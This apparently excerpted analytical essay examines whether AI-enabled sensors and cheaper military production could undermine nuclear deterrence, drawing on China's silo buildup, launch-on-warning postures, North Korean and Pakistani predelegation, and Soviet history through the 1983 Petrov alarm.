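In the 2006 argument that Wu criticized, Lieber and Press also held that nuclear superiority would give the United States leverage in a crisis. Pimpale thinks several of their assumptions were optimistic. Green and Long argue that superiority can provide leverage even without the ability to carry out a perfect strike. In their view, the side more willing to risk war tends to win a nuclear crisis. A side with a reasonable chance of limiting its losses can run greater risks, and its opponent knows that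 it can.

How much this helps the stronger side depends on how much each side values the disputed issue. Suppose the stronger side values it at 1 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. It should accept at most a 1 percent risk of war. The weaker side values the issue at 10 and would also lose 100, so it should accept up to 10 percent. If sensors and missile defences halve the stronger side's losses, it can accept a 2 percent risk, but it still gives way first. To match the weaker side, it would have to cut its losses by 90 percent.

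Glaser and Fetter expect this imbalance over Taiwan, which China regards as part of its homeland and which they consider an important but secondary American interest. They also think the United States and Japan can already deter a major Chinese attack on Japan with conventional forces, so nuclear superiority would add little there. Green and Long reply that China would start such a crisis only if it felt its vital interests were at stake, and that it would then pay less attention to the conventional balance. That is plausible, but it implies that China would be ready to accept high risks, which would weaken any American leverage.

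Glaser and Fetter quantify the doubt that would remain. In 2016 China had about 25 mobile intercontinental missiles, and they expected these to survive an American attack. If 80 percent launched successfully, the United States would face 20 missiles. Firing two interceptors at each warhead, with a 30 percent chance of success apiece, would let about ten through. But the estimate assumes that China moves its missiles out early, operates them well, can fire them from unprepared sites and keeps its command system working. They say the United States would do much better if any of these assumptions failed. An article in War on the Rocks makes the more confident prediction that both Chinese and Russian forces will stay survivable enough to make a preemptive strike pointless.

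Green and Long call this reasoning the "fallacy of the last move", because each countermeasure can itself be countered. A decoy may fool a radar but not a sensor that records many wavelengths of light. Mountain valleys block some radar beams but leave the launchers only a few steep roads. China might lose satellite navigation in a war and have to fire from surveyed sites after all. These are fair points, but the attacker's latest sensor can be countered too. The outcome is therefore uncertain, which may be enough for a contest of nerves but is a poor basis for a disarming strike.

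North Korea may be the best real test, although the evidence is mixed. James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that an enormous American advantage has given Washington no noticeable power to stop the country's nuclear programme. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk, so a small state that cares enough can outbid a large one. But Washington is asking a government to give up its main protection, which is an unusually hard demand, and superiority might help with smaller ones. The artillery aimed at Seoul may also explain some of the American restraint.

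### Would a president trust the machine?

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani imagined telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons "with 100% certainty". The president might not believe it. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also think that a rival would keep adding decoys and other countermeasures, and that an attacker would have to find every submarine, launcher and silo at the same moment. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make the attack a disaster.

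Their argument assumes that leaders will demand near certainty and that rivals will have time to respond. The first assumption is strongest in peacetime, when a president who has doubts can choose not to act. But a president who believed that missiles were about to launch might act on a system that was only probably right. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that the second assumption could fail. A breakthrough might briefly expose a rival's forces before the rival could adapt, and very rapid AI progress could make such openings more likely. Winter-Levy cites America's success in tracking Soviet submarines as an earlier example, but says an attacker would also have to destroy the rest of the arsenal.

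Fearon is more confident that the doubt will last. A disarming strike on a well-prepared opponent would need a great many things to go right, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. AGI might produce better simulations, but a government would have trouble telling whether they were better or only more convincing. The opponent could also pick its launchers' routes at random, so no amount of intelligence could predict them. This is a good argument against prediction, but a sensor that can follow a launcher doesn't need to predict its route. The argument also applies better to China than to a state with ten missiles and few roads.

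Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether advanced AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal. They note that nuclear weapons are simple, many are under the sea, and a bomb with no network connection can't be hacked. But AI might attack the systems that carry launch orders. They worry more about how governments would react if their arsenals merely seemed to be in danger. Governments might, for example, give more people the authority to launch or set weapons to fire automatically. On this view, the race to build advanced AI could make a crisis more dangerous even if the technology never locates any launchers.

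Most of the examples are American, and the United States has submarines, bombers and silos to fall back on. A state that depends mainly on hidden launchers has fewer reserves, so its leaders could panic sooner and on weaker evidence.

### Could mass production remove the doubt?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that an attacker might not need perfect sensors if it could build enough of everything else. To carry out a disarming strike, the attacker's leaders have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons, and its forces have to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever survives. Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has kept these military tasks out of reach. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold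 for the country that leads in AI.

The savings would pay for large networks of radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might cut the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. A lower death toll would make such a strike easier for a leader to contemplate.

The forecast about AI looks cautious. In the longer study, Pimpale predicted that AI would complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, and in 2026 it already often completes tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The cost forecast is less secure. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales account for 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of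 that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

Pimpale expects some of that drop to come from cheaper components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Mass production would also spread the design work over many more units. But welding, launching and testing take time, and Pimpale concedes that the speed of real experiments would eventually limit progress.

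Pimpale's missile defence example needs an even larger fall in costs. An interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the defender spends more than the attacker on every shot. If AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the advantage is reversed. A tenfold cut would only match the price of the missile, and stopping each missile might take several interceptors.

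But the attacker's defences would only have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an internet forum, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the earth at any moment. If that ratio holds for larger attacks, the roughly 100,000 orbiting interceptors imagined in Pimpale's longer study could stop about 60 such missiles launched together. That would be far too few to stop China's whole force, but it could be enough to stop the missiles left after a fairly successful first strike.

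Timing is another problem for this plan. Pimpale considers a surprise attack easiest to carry out in peacetime, when the launchers are in their garrisons and few submarines are at sea. Glaser and Fetter consider such an attack implausible because a leader would gain almost nothing from it. The reasons to attack are stronger in a crisis, but by then a prepared opponent has sent its launchers out to hide. The first hours of a crisis may be the most dangerous, when leaders are frightened but the launchers are still in their garrisons.

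The weaker side would also respond while the attacker was building. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to prepare, and expects it to improve its weapons faster than the weaker side could adapt. According to the forum post, a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible but not certain enough to justify the risk. That doubt would give the weaker side time, which helps only if it can use the time to develop its own AI and better-protected weapons.

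China could do both, but North Korea has perhaps ten intercontinental missiles and little prospect of competing in AI. A defence that could stop 60 missiles could stop North Korea's entire long-range force without a first strike or any need to find its launchers.

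## Does the fear of being seen make arsenals grow?

A government that fears its weapons could be found and destroyed can build more of them. China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019, and several scholars think it did so because its leaders feared an American first strike. If these scholars are right, better sensors should lead other governments with exposed arsenals to build more weapons too. But China's leaders have never explained the buildup in detail, and a government with different motives might have bought many of the same missiles.

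### How large is the buildup?

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, according to *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a round figure of 600, with more in production. The Pentagon's figures, quoted in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), show steeper growth because they start lower, at 200 warheads in 2020, and reach 600 in 2024.

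The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. By Zhang's figures, China has added about 47 a year since 2019 and would have to add about 95 a year for the next four years to reach 1,000. Yet the Pentagon's December 2025 report found that production had slowed, according to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026). *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) disputes that finding. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Pentagon's projection for 2030 seems to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2021. Several earlier American estimates of the stockpile's growth proved wrong, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024).

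Bomb material may also limit growth. By Wu's older estimate, China had enough for about 1,090 warheads with nothing left in reserve, so an arsenal of 1,000 would use nearly all of it unless China has made more. Zhang thinks this is a weaker constraint than people often assume. China has also expanded a site in Sichuan that makes warhead cores and assembles warheads.

The most visible part of the buildup is some 320 silos for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles, in the three fields that analysts spotted in 2021.

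### How numbers replace concealment

Suppose a government wants W warheads to land on its rival after a first strike. It expects a share s of its force to survive and a share f of the survivors to get past missile defences. On average it needs

N = W / (s × f)

warheads in total. If W is 20, s is 20 percent and there are no defences, N is 100. If better sensors halve s, N rises to 200. If defences then stop half the survivors, N rises to 400. The government is no more ambitious than before, since it still wants only 20 warheads to land.

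Chinese leaders have traditionally set W low. Zhang quotes Mao telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. But most of China's 290 warheads in 2019 were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Once China's leaders worried mainly about the United States, they would have had a reason to expand their arsenal even if American sensors had not improved.

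Silos help in a different way, by using up the attacker's warheads. An attacker that assigns two warheads to each of 320 silos needs 640. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If Washington kept half of those for Russia, as CSIS assumed, it would have 775 for China and only 135 left after attacking the silos.

China also has about 130 road-mobile intercontinental launchers. At Li's figure of 2 to 16 warheads per launcher, the remaining 135 warheads could cover 8 to 67 of them. The visible silos would thus protect the hidden launchers. This protection is much weaker if the launchers are still in their garrisons, where a single warhead could destroy several.

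Conventional cruise missiles can't reach China's silo fields, so an attacker would have to attack the silos with nuclear weapons. This removes some of the doubt about whether China's no-first-use pledge would allow it to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Which silos hold missiles?

The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military said that at least some of the new silos held missiles. The 2025 edition said China had "likely loaded more than 100", but analysts at the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this. WLRN (2026) reported that in May 2026 Korda still could not confirm that any of the fields held warheads. Missiles in the silos may not have warheads on them, since China is thought to store most of its warheads separately.

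The State Department has said that American intelligence expects China to fill every silo. TWZ's *A guide to China’s growing long-range nuclear missile arsenal* mentions another possibility, a "shell game" in which some silos stay empty. In the late 1970s, the United States proposed a similar scheme that would have moved 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, but it never built the shelters.

The secret of which silos are full can be worth a great deal. Imagine that China has put 100 missiles in its 320 silos, and that an attacker can spare 320 warheads, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If misses are independent, the results are:

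| What the attacker knows | Warheads per silo | Missiles that survive on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which silos are full | 1 on each of 320 | 10 | almost zero |
| Exactly which silos are full | 3 on each of 100 | 0.1 | 90% |

China would be practising opacity here by hiding which silos hold missiles, even though the attacker knows where every silo is.

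China may find it hard to hide which silos are full. Crews have to bring each large missile to a place that rivals already watch, and software can check images of 320 fixed points more easily than it can find trucks on mountain roads. China could stage false deliveries or load the silos under shelters. The Pentagon's figure suggests that American intelligence can detect some of the loading, but a government can estimate the total fairly well without knowing which silos are full.

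Some silos that hold missiles may also be useless. Kristensen and colleagues cite a reported American intelligence finding from January 2024 that corruption had left some silo lids faulty and some missile parts filled with water. An attacker still couldn't safely ignore a silo reported to be faulty, because China might have repaired it.

China said almost nothing about its silo fields for five years. In September 2026, a source directly linked to the Chinese state spoke publicly about them for the first time since their discovery, according to Jutarnji list's *FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026).

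### Why did China build?

Zhang argues that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, its leaders judged the force sufficient and stopped expanding it and making bomb material. After 2011 they saw the United States as the main enemy, and they decided the size of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. In Zhang's account, they worried most that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could together remove China's ability to retaliate.

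Henrik Stålhane Hiim, whose work Cheng cites, also stresses Chinese fears about American weapons. Chinese publications give this view some support. In 2018 Chinese experts warned that the lack of redundancy in China's nuclear force might tempt the United States into nuclear threats. In 2019 others, in a debate mainly among researchers at the missile force's engineering university, urged China to build silos faster. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University recommended a mixture of silos and mobile missiles. These writings all appeared before outsiders found the silo fields, so they were not written to excuse a programme that had already been exposed.

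American officials have offered a more alarming explanation. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, called the buildup a "strategic breakout". Frank Kendall, the air force secretary, said it could give China "a de facto first-strike capability". Lyle Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the minimum*, calls Kendall's claim a gross exaggeration, because China can't destroy America's missile submarines. The United States had 3,708 warheads in its military stockpile at the time, about eleven times as many as China. If China reached 1,000 and the American stockpile stayed the same, the United States would still have nearly four times as many. Cheng also thinks parity is probably not the goal.

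But China doesn't need parity to pressure its neighbours. Asia Times cites Sajjad Ahamed's argument that the arsenal serves as a "backstop" for conventional and lesser forms of pressure, especially on Taiwan. If Washington can't threaten China with a disarming strike, China can use its other forces with less fear. Some Western diplomats and analysts quoted by The Jerusalem Post go further and think China might make nuclear threats to keep other countries out of a war over Taiwan.

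The argument about Taiwan is hard to separate from the argument about vulnerability, since both give China a reason to build a force that can survive a first strike. Lyle Goldstein combines them. He thinks China wants to secure its ability to retaliate so that the United States can't use nuclear superiority to stop it from taking Taiwan.

A third group of explanations concerns politics and status. Tong Zhao thinks Chinese leaders came to believe that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, according to Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*. Zhao also says that many senior Chinese officials and experts don't know what the government's nuclear strategy is. If so, Xi may never have asked how many missiles would survive an attack, and the experts' articles may reveal little about why he approved the buildup. This is a serious problem for Zhang and Hiim, who rely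 heavily on Chinese writings. Censorship makes the problem worse, because authors have good reason to describe their government's weapons as defensive.

The three explanations do lead to different expectations:

| Evidence | Fear of a first strike | Parity or coercion | Status and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China buys | Mobile missiles, quieter submarines, decoys | Accurate low-yield weapons and the sensors to aim them | One of everything, including weapons unlikely to survive |
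| Where growth stops | When enough weapons would survive | Near the American total, or once China has many options for limited strikes | When China looks like a leading nuclear power |
| Effect of American limits on missile defence | Slower growth | Little change | Little change |

China's purchases so far support more than one explanation. The silo fields and mobile missiles fit the fear of a first strike, particularly because the missile that seems intended for the silos carries a single warhead, so an attacker would use two warheads to destroy one. But China is also building bombers, additional noisy submarines and new silos for the liquid-fuelled DF-5, all of which look like poor ways to survive an American attack. The desire for status explains those better. The Pentagon says that China also wants low-yield warheads, which would support the coercion argument, but it has not published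 proof that China has any.

The pause in the 1980s is the best evidence that China stops expanding its arsenal when its leaders think they have enough. But it is only one case, and relations with Moscow were improving by the end of the decade. Nobody has tried the third test, because the United States has not limited its missile defences since the buildup began.

The evidence favours vulnerability as the main reason China built the silo fields, with status a likely lesser reason. The evidence doesn't show whether China's leaders wanted a safer deterrent for its own sake or for a future conflict over Taiwan.

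### Did better sensors or AI cause it?

AI probably did not determine the original scale of the buildup. If Zhang's dates are right, China's leaders chose that scale a year or two before the Pentagon launched Project Maven. Concern about other American surveillance technology could have influenced them. Li had analysed the threat from American radar satellites in 2007, and a 2022 Pentagon report listed American space surveillance among the technologies that worried China.

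China's public explanations put more weight on missile defence. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 accuses the United States of strengthening its "war-fighting capabilities" and deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and attack. According to Liang, the paper says China is improving early warning, command, penetration of defences, rapid response and survivability. It does not confirm the silo buildup or explain how many warheads China needs.

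Li and Wu come closer to blaming sensors when they argue that American knowledge of where Chinese weapons are matters more than how many weapons each side has. But they use this to explain why China's force is vulnerable, not why China enlarged it. None of these Chinese sources cites AI as a reason to build more weapons. This omission is weak evidence about secret discussions, and AI could still influence how much further the buildup goes.

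China's missile crews still practise hiding from satellites. 凤凰网's *东风-26夜间拉动，最新演练画面曝光* (2026) reproduces a Chinese state television report on a night exercise by a missile unit, equipped with the DF-26 according to the headline. The commander learns that a radar satellite will pass over in ten minutes and orders the crews to hide. But the silo fields are in open desert, where anyone can photograph them. That choice makes more sense for a government that expected its rivals to find some of its weapons whatever it did than for one that feared only discovery.

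### Does North Korea fit the same explanation?

The fear of being seen only partly explains North Korea's buildup. Kim Jong Un called for an "exponential increase" in the country's arsenal at the end of 2022, and published estimates have since risen from about 50 assembled warheads in 2024 to about 60 in January 2026. South Korea's Kill Chain and American surveillance give Kim good reason to fear a disarming strike. But he linked the increase to mass production of tactical weapons, which suggests that North Korea also wants them for battlefield use against South Korea.

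North Korea's 200 or more launchers for shorter-range missiles may partly serve as decoys, like China's empty silos, because probably no more than one in five has a nuclear warhead. This could be unintended, since North Korea would want most of the launchers for conventional missiles anyway.

Building more missiles would, by itself, do little to improve North Korea's ability to strike the United States. If 5 percent of its intercontinental missiles survived a first strike and one warhead in 16 got past American interceptors, North Korea would need 320 missiles to land one warhead on average, and it has at least ten. If 50 percent survived, it would need only 32. A country with little bomb material therefore gains much more from better hiding places and decoys than from more warheads, at least until it has enough surviving missiles to exhaust the interceptors.

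### How have Washington and New Delhi reacted?

In 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared China's test of a hypersonic weapon to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Two years later a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended that the United States prepare to load reserve warheads onto its missiles and put more regional nuclear weapons in Asia. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence, later named Golden Dome, that would protect the country against major powers as well as smaller ones. Russia's arsenal is part of the reason for all these plans, so China's silos are not their only cause.

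Each of these measures would give China a reason to expand its arsenal. Zhang expects the arsenal's final size to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that Washington builds. Zhao (2026) thinks, in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, that widening gaps in perception now shape the US-China relationship more than deliberate strategy does. Talks that might narrow those gaps look unlikely. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 25* reports that Beijing still believes it is at a disadvantage and will not soon agree to any arms control with Washington. China's official position is that the United States and Russia must reduce their arsenals first.

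India's reaction is harder to identify. Cunningham and Fravel have suggested that China's nuclear-armed DF-26s may be meant mainly for India and Russia. In March 2024 India tested more than one warhead on its Agni-V missile, which can reach most of China. But India first flew the Agni-V in 2012, long before China began the silo fields, so the test is poor evidence of a response to them. Even if India acquired missiles with several accurate warheads because of China, they would matter to Pakistan, because they would let India attack more Pakistani launchers at once.

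### When does building more make a country safer?

Extra weapons help most when the attacker is short of warheads and can't easily get more. The United States can easily get more because it has over 640 in reserve. If it added 640 to its deployed force, it could attack all 320 silos twice and still have 775 warheads for other Chinese targets. China's mobile launchers would then lose most of the protection the silos give them.

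Expanding its arsenal brings a weaker state more lasting benefit if the new weapons are well hidden on land or on quiet submarines, because extra American warheads can't make up for failing to find a launcher. Additional missiles also help against a small missile defence, which can run out of interceptors, but they help less against one that the stronger side can afford to keep expanding.

Much depends on whether the stronger side gives up seeking nuclear superiority. Lyle Goldstein thinks a larger Chinese arsenal could make all governments more cautious by convincing Washington that such superiority is useless. Glaser and Fetter likewise want the United States to abandon damage limitation against China. The Cold War is a discouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads when Reagan ordered the 1985 programme against its mobile missiles.

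Secrecy makes restraint less likely. Cheng finds that uncertainty about China's plans has led some American officials to assume the worst, including that China wants parity. Empty silos add to that fear, because American planners have to treat each one as a target that may hold a missile aimed at them. China could reassure them by showing which silos are empty, but an attacker would then know which ones it could ignore.

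## Does exposure push states to launch on warning?

A silo that anyone can photograph is still useful if its missile leaves before the attacker's warhead arrives. Launch on warning therefore lets an exposed state deter without hiding its missiles, but the state has to detect an attack, decide what to do and fire within minutes. The United States has had this option since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), and China seems to be preparing for it.

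### Doubt about speed instead of location

Suppose a country has 100 missiles in silos, and a rival's attack would certainly destroy any still there when the warheads land. If the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the country will fire in time, it expects an 80 percent chance of no retaliation and a 20 percent chance of facing 100 missiles. Better sensors for finding launchers wouldn't change either figure.

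Unlike adding hidden launchers, building more silo missiles wouldn't change the odds either, because silo missiles fired on warning mostly escape or are destroyed together. A second hundred would double the harm the attacker might suffer, but the attacker would still have an 80 percent chance of suffering none.

The attacker also gets new targets. It can try to blind the warning satellites, destroy the radars, or cut the links between the leaders and the silos. There are far fewer of these than missiles, and a large fixed radar can't be hidden.

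### Thirty minutes or ten

The National Security Archive quotes Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, as noting in 1959 that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its missiles "before they are destroyed".

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) divides a launch decision into three phases: assessing the situation, working out a response, and sending the order. The table shows how much time these might leave. The satellite times are the Pentagon's figures for China's system. For an intercontinental missile, the radar gives 15 minutes' notice, as the first American warning radars did. The ten-minute flight time for a submarine-launched missile comes from the RAND model that Geist and Lohn described. The other figures are assumptions, including five minutes for the order to reach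 the crews and for the missiles to get clear.

| Minutes after the attacker fires | Intercontinental missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 10-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Radar confirms the attack | 15 | 6 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 25 | 5 |
| Time to decide on the satellite alert alone | 21 | 1 |
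| Time to decide after radar confirmation | 10 | none |

Officials would spend part of this time reaching the leader and explaining the alert. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* puts an American president's decision time at zero to 20 minutes, and notes that the sensors can't detect whether the incoming warheads are armed. Hans Kristensen, quoted by Cheng, expects a Chinese version to leave only "a couple of minutes of deliberation before impact".

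Submarines are the attacker's best way to shorten the warning time. A missile on a low, flat path arrives sooner than one on a normal path. *Launch on warning*, an online encyclopedia article, describes another tactic, in which submarine warheads explode high above the silos every minute or so to disrupt any launch until the main attack arrives. China's western silo fields are far inland, which would probably add a few minutes to a submarine missile's flight.

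Leaders can always hold fire and wait. Chambers and colleagues point out that waiting is less dangerous if the rest of the force can survive an attack. An American president who distrusts an alarm still has submarines at sea that could retaliate. A state with most of its weapons in exposed silos could lose them by waiting, so the states with the strongest reason to launch on warning are also under the most pressure to believe a false alarm.

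### What has China built?

China's 2015 defence white paper was the first to say the country would improve strategic early warning for its nuclear forces, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time. Cheng lists three Chinese satellites that outsiders believe can detect missile launches, although China describes them as communications satellites. Cheng also lists large warning radars at five sites, from Xinjiang in the far west to Heilongjiang in the north-east.

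The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (December 2025) says China probably added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The radars can probably then check the alarm while the missile is still thousands of kilometres away.

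In December 2024, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The US Department of Defense takes this as a sign that China can launch several silo missiles rapidly, which launch on warning requires. It also thinks the missiles in China's new silos are very likely meant for launch on warning.

In September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test over the ocean since 1980. Decker Eveleth suggested that China may have been rehearsing launch on warning, while the Department of Defense thinks it was probably practising a show of force for use in a crisis. China had told Washington about the launch beforehand, so the test is weak evidence of how quickly crews could react to a surprise.

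*The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (Cunningham, 2023) cites a 2021 Pentagon report that Chinese missile brigades assign a battalion to be ready to launch and move units to standby positions as often as once a month. But Cheng cites an estimate that only about 24 Chinese warheads are on their missiles in peacetime. A missile without a warhead can't be used in a launch on warning, so either that estimate is out of date or most of the new silos aren't ready for such a launch.

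### Has China adopted the posture?

American assessments differ on how far China has moved toward launch on warning, which China calls "early warning counterstrike." The DIA judged in 2024 that China was bringing its newer silos into this posture. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting it. The Department of Defense says only that China "probably made progress on its attempts" in 2024 and will keep refining the capability for the rest of the decade.

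Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has the warning systems, alerted missiles and command structure for a basic launch-on-warning posture but doesn't seem to have adopted one. Cunningham suggests this may be because warning systems take years to build, so a government might start early to have the option later. Cunningham also cites a study of Chinese sources that found much discussion but no clear decision. Liang notes that China's November 2025 white paper also stops short of confirming the Pentagon's claim.

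There is strong evidence that China has built the equipment to launch on warning, some evidence that its crews practise using it, and weak evidence that its leaders have decided to fire before impact.

The largest gap concerns who would give the order. Cunningham says that the Politburo Standing Committee, which runs the Communist Party, and the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, must both agree even to put nuclear weapons on alert. The two bodies could hardly meet and agree in ten minutes. To launch on warning, China would need to let Xi decide alone or leave standing instructions, and nobody outside China has shown that it has done either. Cheng doubts that Xi would give generals launch authority in advance, because of the purges of the missile force's leadership.

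It is also unclear how much exposure explains China's interest in launching on warning. Writers at the missile force's engineering university argue that it would spare China the passive position of striking back only after a nuclear explosion. Cunningham thinks the silos could reflect a plan to launch on warning, but they could equally reflect Chinese worries about mobile missiles, including their survivability and cost. AI can't have started this interest, because the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* described firing before the enemy's warheads explode, four years before the Pentagon began Project Maven.

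### Does it break the no-first-use pledge?

The 2013 text holds that launch on warning doesn't violate no first use, provided China has confirmed that the enemy has launched nuclear missiles. On this reading, the enemy uses nuclear weapons first when it fires them, not when they explode. But Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that launch on warning would violate no first use and urged every nuclear state to give up the practice.

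The disagreement hardly matters if the warning is correct, because the explosions would follow within minutes anyway. But if China launched on a false warning, it would start a nuclear war while believing that it had kept its pledge, so the pledge would be only as reliable as the sensors. The problem is worse if the incoming missiles carry conventional warheads, because no satellite can distinguish them from nuclear ones in flight.

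### How did Moscow react when it doubted its own missiles?

The Soviet Union is the best historical test because its leaders feared an American first strike and knew their silos were weak. Green and Long argued in a 2017 article that Moscow was unsure it could keep a secure second-strike capability. A good deal of evidence from Soviet documents and interviews supports this view.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used papers from Soviet archives to reconstruct the state of the silos. Those built in the 1960s could withstand no more than 30 pounds per square inch, compared with up to 2,000 for American Minuteman silos in the early 1980s. Around 1970, Soviet officials fought over what to do in a dispute that became known as the "small civil war". Those who wanted missiles that could survive an attack won out over those who would have kept the vulnerable ones, which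 were useful mainly for striking first. But the work was slow, and about 40 percent of the country's 1,400 silos were still soft in 1979.

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises a Pentagon contractor's study, based on interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers. In the 1960s, Grechko and other Soviet military leaders thought retaliation would be nearly impossible after a surprise attack, so they wanted to be able to strike first if they saw one coming. The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, opposed both preemption and launch on warning, and forbade officials even to discuss the subject.

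Soviet political leaders later demanded harder silos and better warning, and the military emphasized launch on warning more. Preemption remained an option until Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Vulnerability pushed Moscow towards launch on warning, but its commanders had first favored preemption, and launch on warning was in some ways more restrained than preemption.

Moscow also feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could give an order. In response, it developed Perimeter, whose command missiles would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the rest of the force. Podvig's figures show these missiles in service from 1984. Engineers also considered an automatic trigger that would respond to the light, ground shock, radiation or air pressure of nuclear explosions.

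The witnesses disagree about whether the trigger ever went into service. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviet Union judged such systems too dangerous and unreliable and stopped work on them. Several others said the Soviet Union deployed the trigger but would have switched it on only in a crisis. Perimeter might have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who expect retaliation even if they are killed have less need to act on an uncertain alarm.

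The United States had a similar scare over its own silos, partly because its intelligence agencies overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. They put the accuracy of the newest ones at 220 to 280 metres, but Podvig's test data show 350 to 400 metres. In 1981 they estimated that two Soviet warheads per silo would destroy about 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force. By Podvig's calculation, Soviet missiles barely reached that level in 1991. Washington responded with new missiles and kept the option to launch on warning, even though the Soviet Union couldn't yet carry out the threat.

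### What can North Korea and Pakistan do instead?

Neither North Korea nor Pakistan is known to have early-warning satellites, and even satellites as good as China's would not give them time to launch before a missile fired from 500 kilometres away landed. Such a missile arrives in about six minutes. On the figures in the table, the alert would take four minutes and the launch another five, so the missile would land about three minutes before the launch was complete.

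Their forces are also too slow to launch on warning. General Selva estimated that a North Korean crew needs about 12 minutes to fire. Pakistan reportedly keeps each warhead in several parts at different sites, so its crews would have to assemble the weapons before they could launch.

North Korea now threatens automatic retaliation. Its law of September 2022 requires nuclear forces to strike immediately, under a preset plan, if an attack endangers the command system. To carry out this threat, the country needs to know only that its leaders are under attack or out of contact; it doesn't need to detect a missile in flight.

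The law doesn't define "automatic". It could refer to a machine like the trigger that Soviet engineers considered, or to officers with orders to fire if Pyongyang goes silent, which would be a form of predelegation. Cheng cites Austin Long's argument that North Korea's leaders might avoid predelegation because they want to keep control themselves. Kim could also have passed the law without arranging anything, since South Korea and the United States can't safely assume it is a bluff.

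The same law allows nuclear use when an attack seems imminent. This lets North Korea act on strategic warning instead of the tactical warning it lacks, though strategic warning is easier to misread.

In Pakistan, the pressure to delegate comes mostly from the short-range Nasr missile. Pakistani officials say the central command authority keeps control of every nuclear weapon. That may be true in peacetime but could change once fighting starts, especially if India disrupts communications.

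Predelegation can work, as Iran's conventional missile force showed in 2026, when local commanders kept firing after Khamenei's death. But with nuclear weapons, one officer's mistake could be catastrophic. If ten commanders could each fire alone, and each had a 1 percent chance of firing wrongly during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be almost 10 percent.

### The alarm of September 1983

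On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported a malfunction, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars found nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

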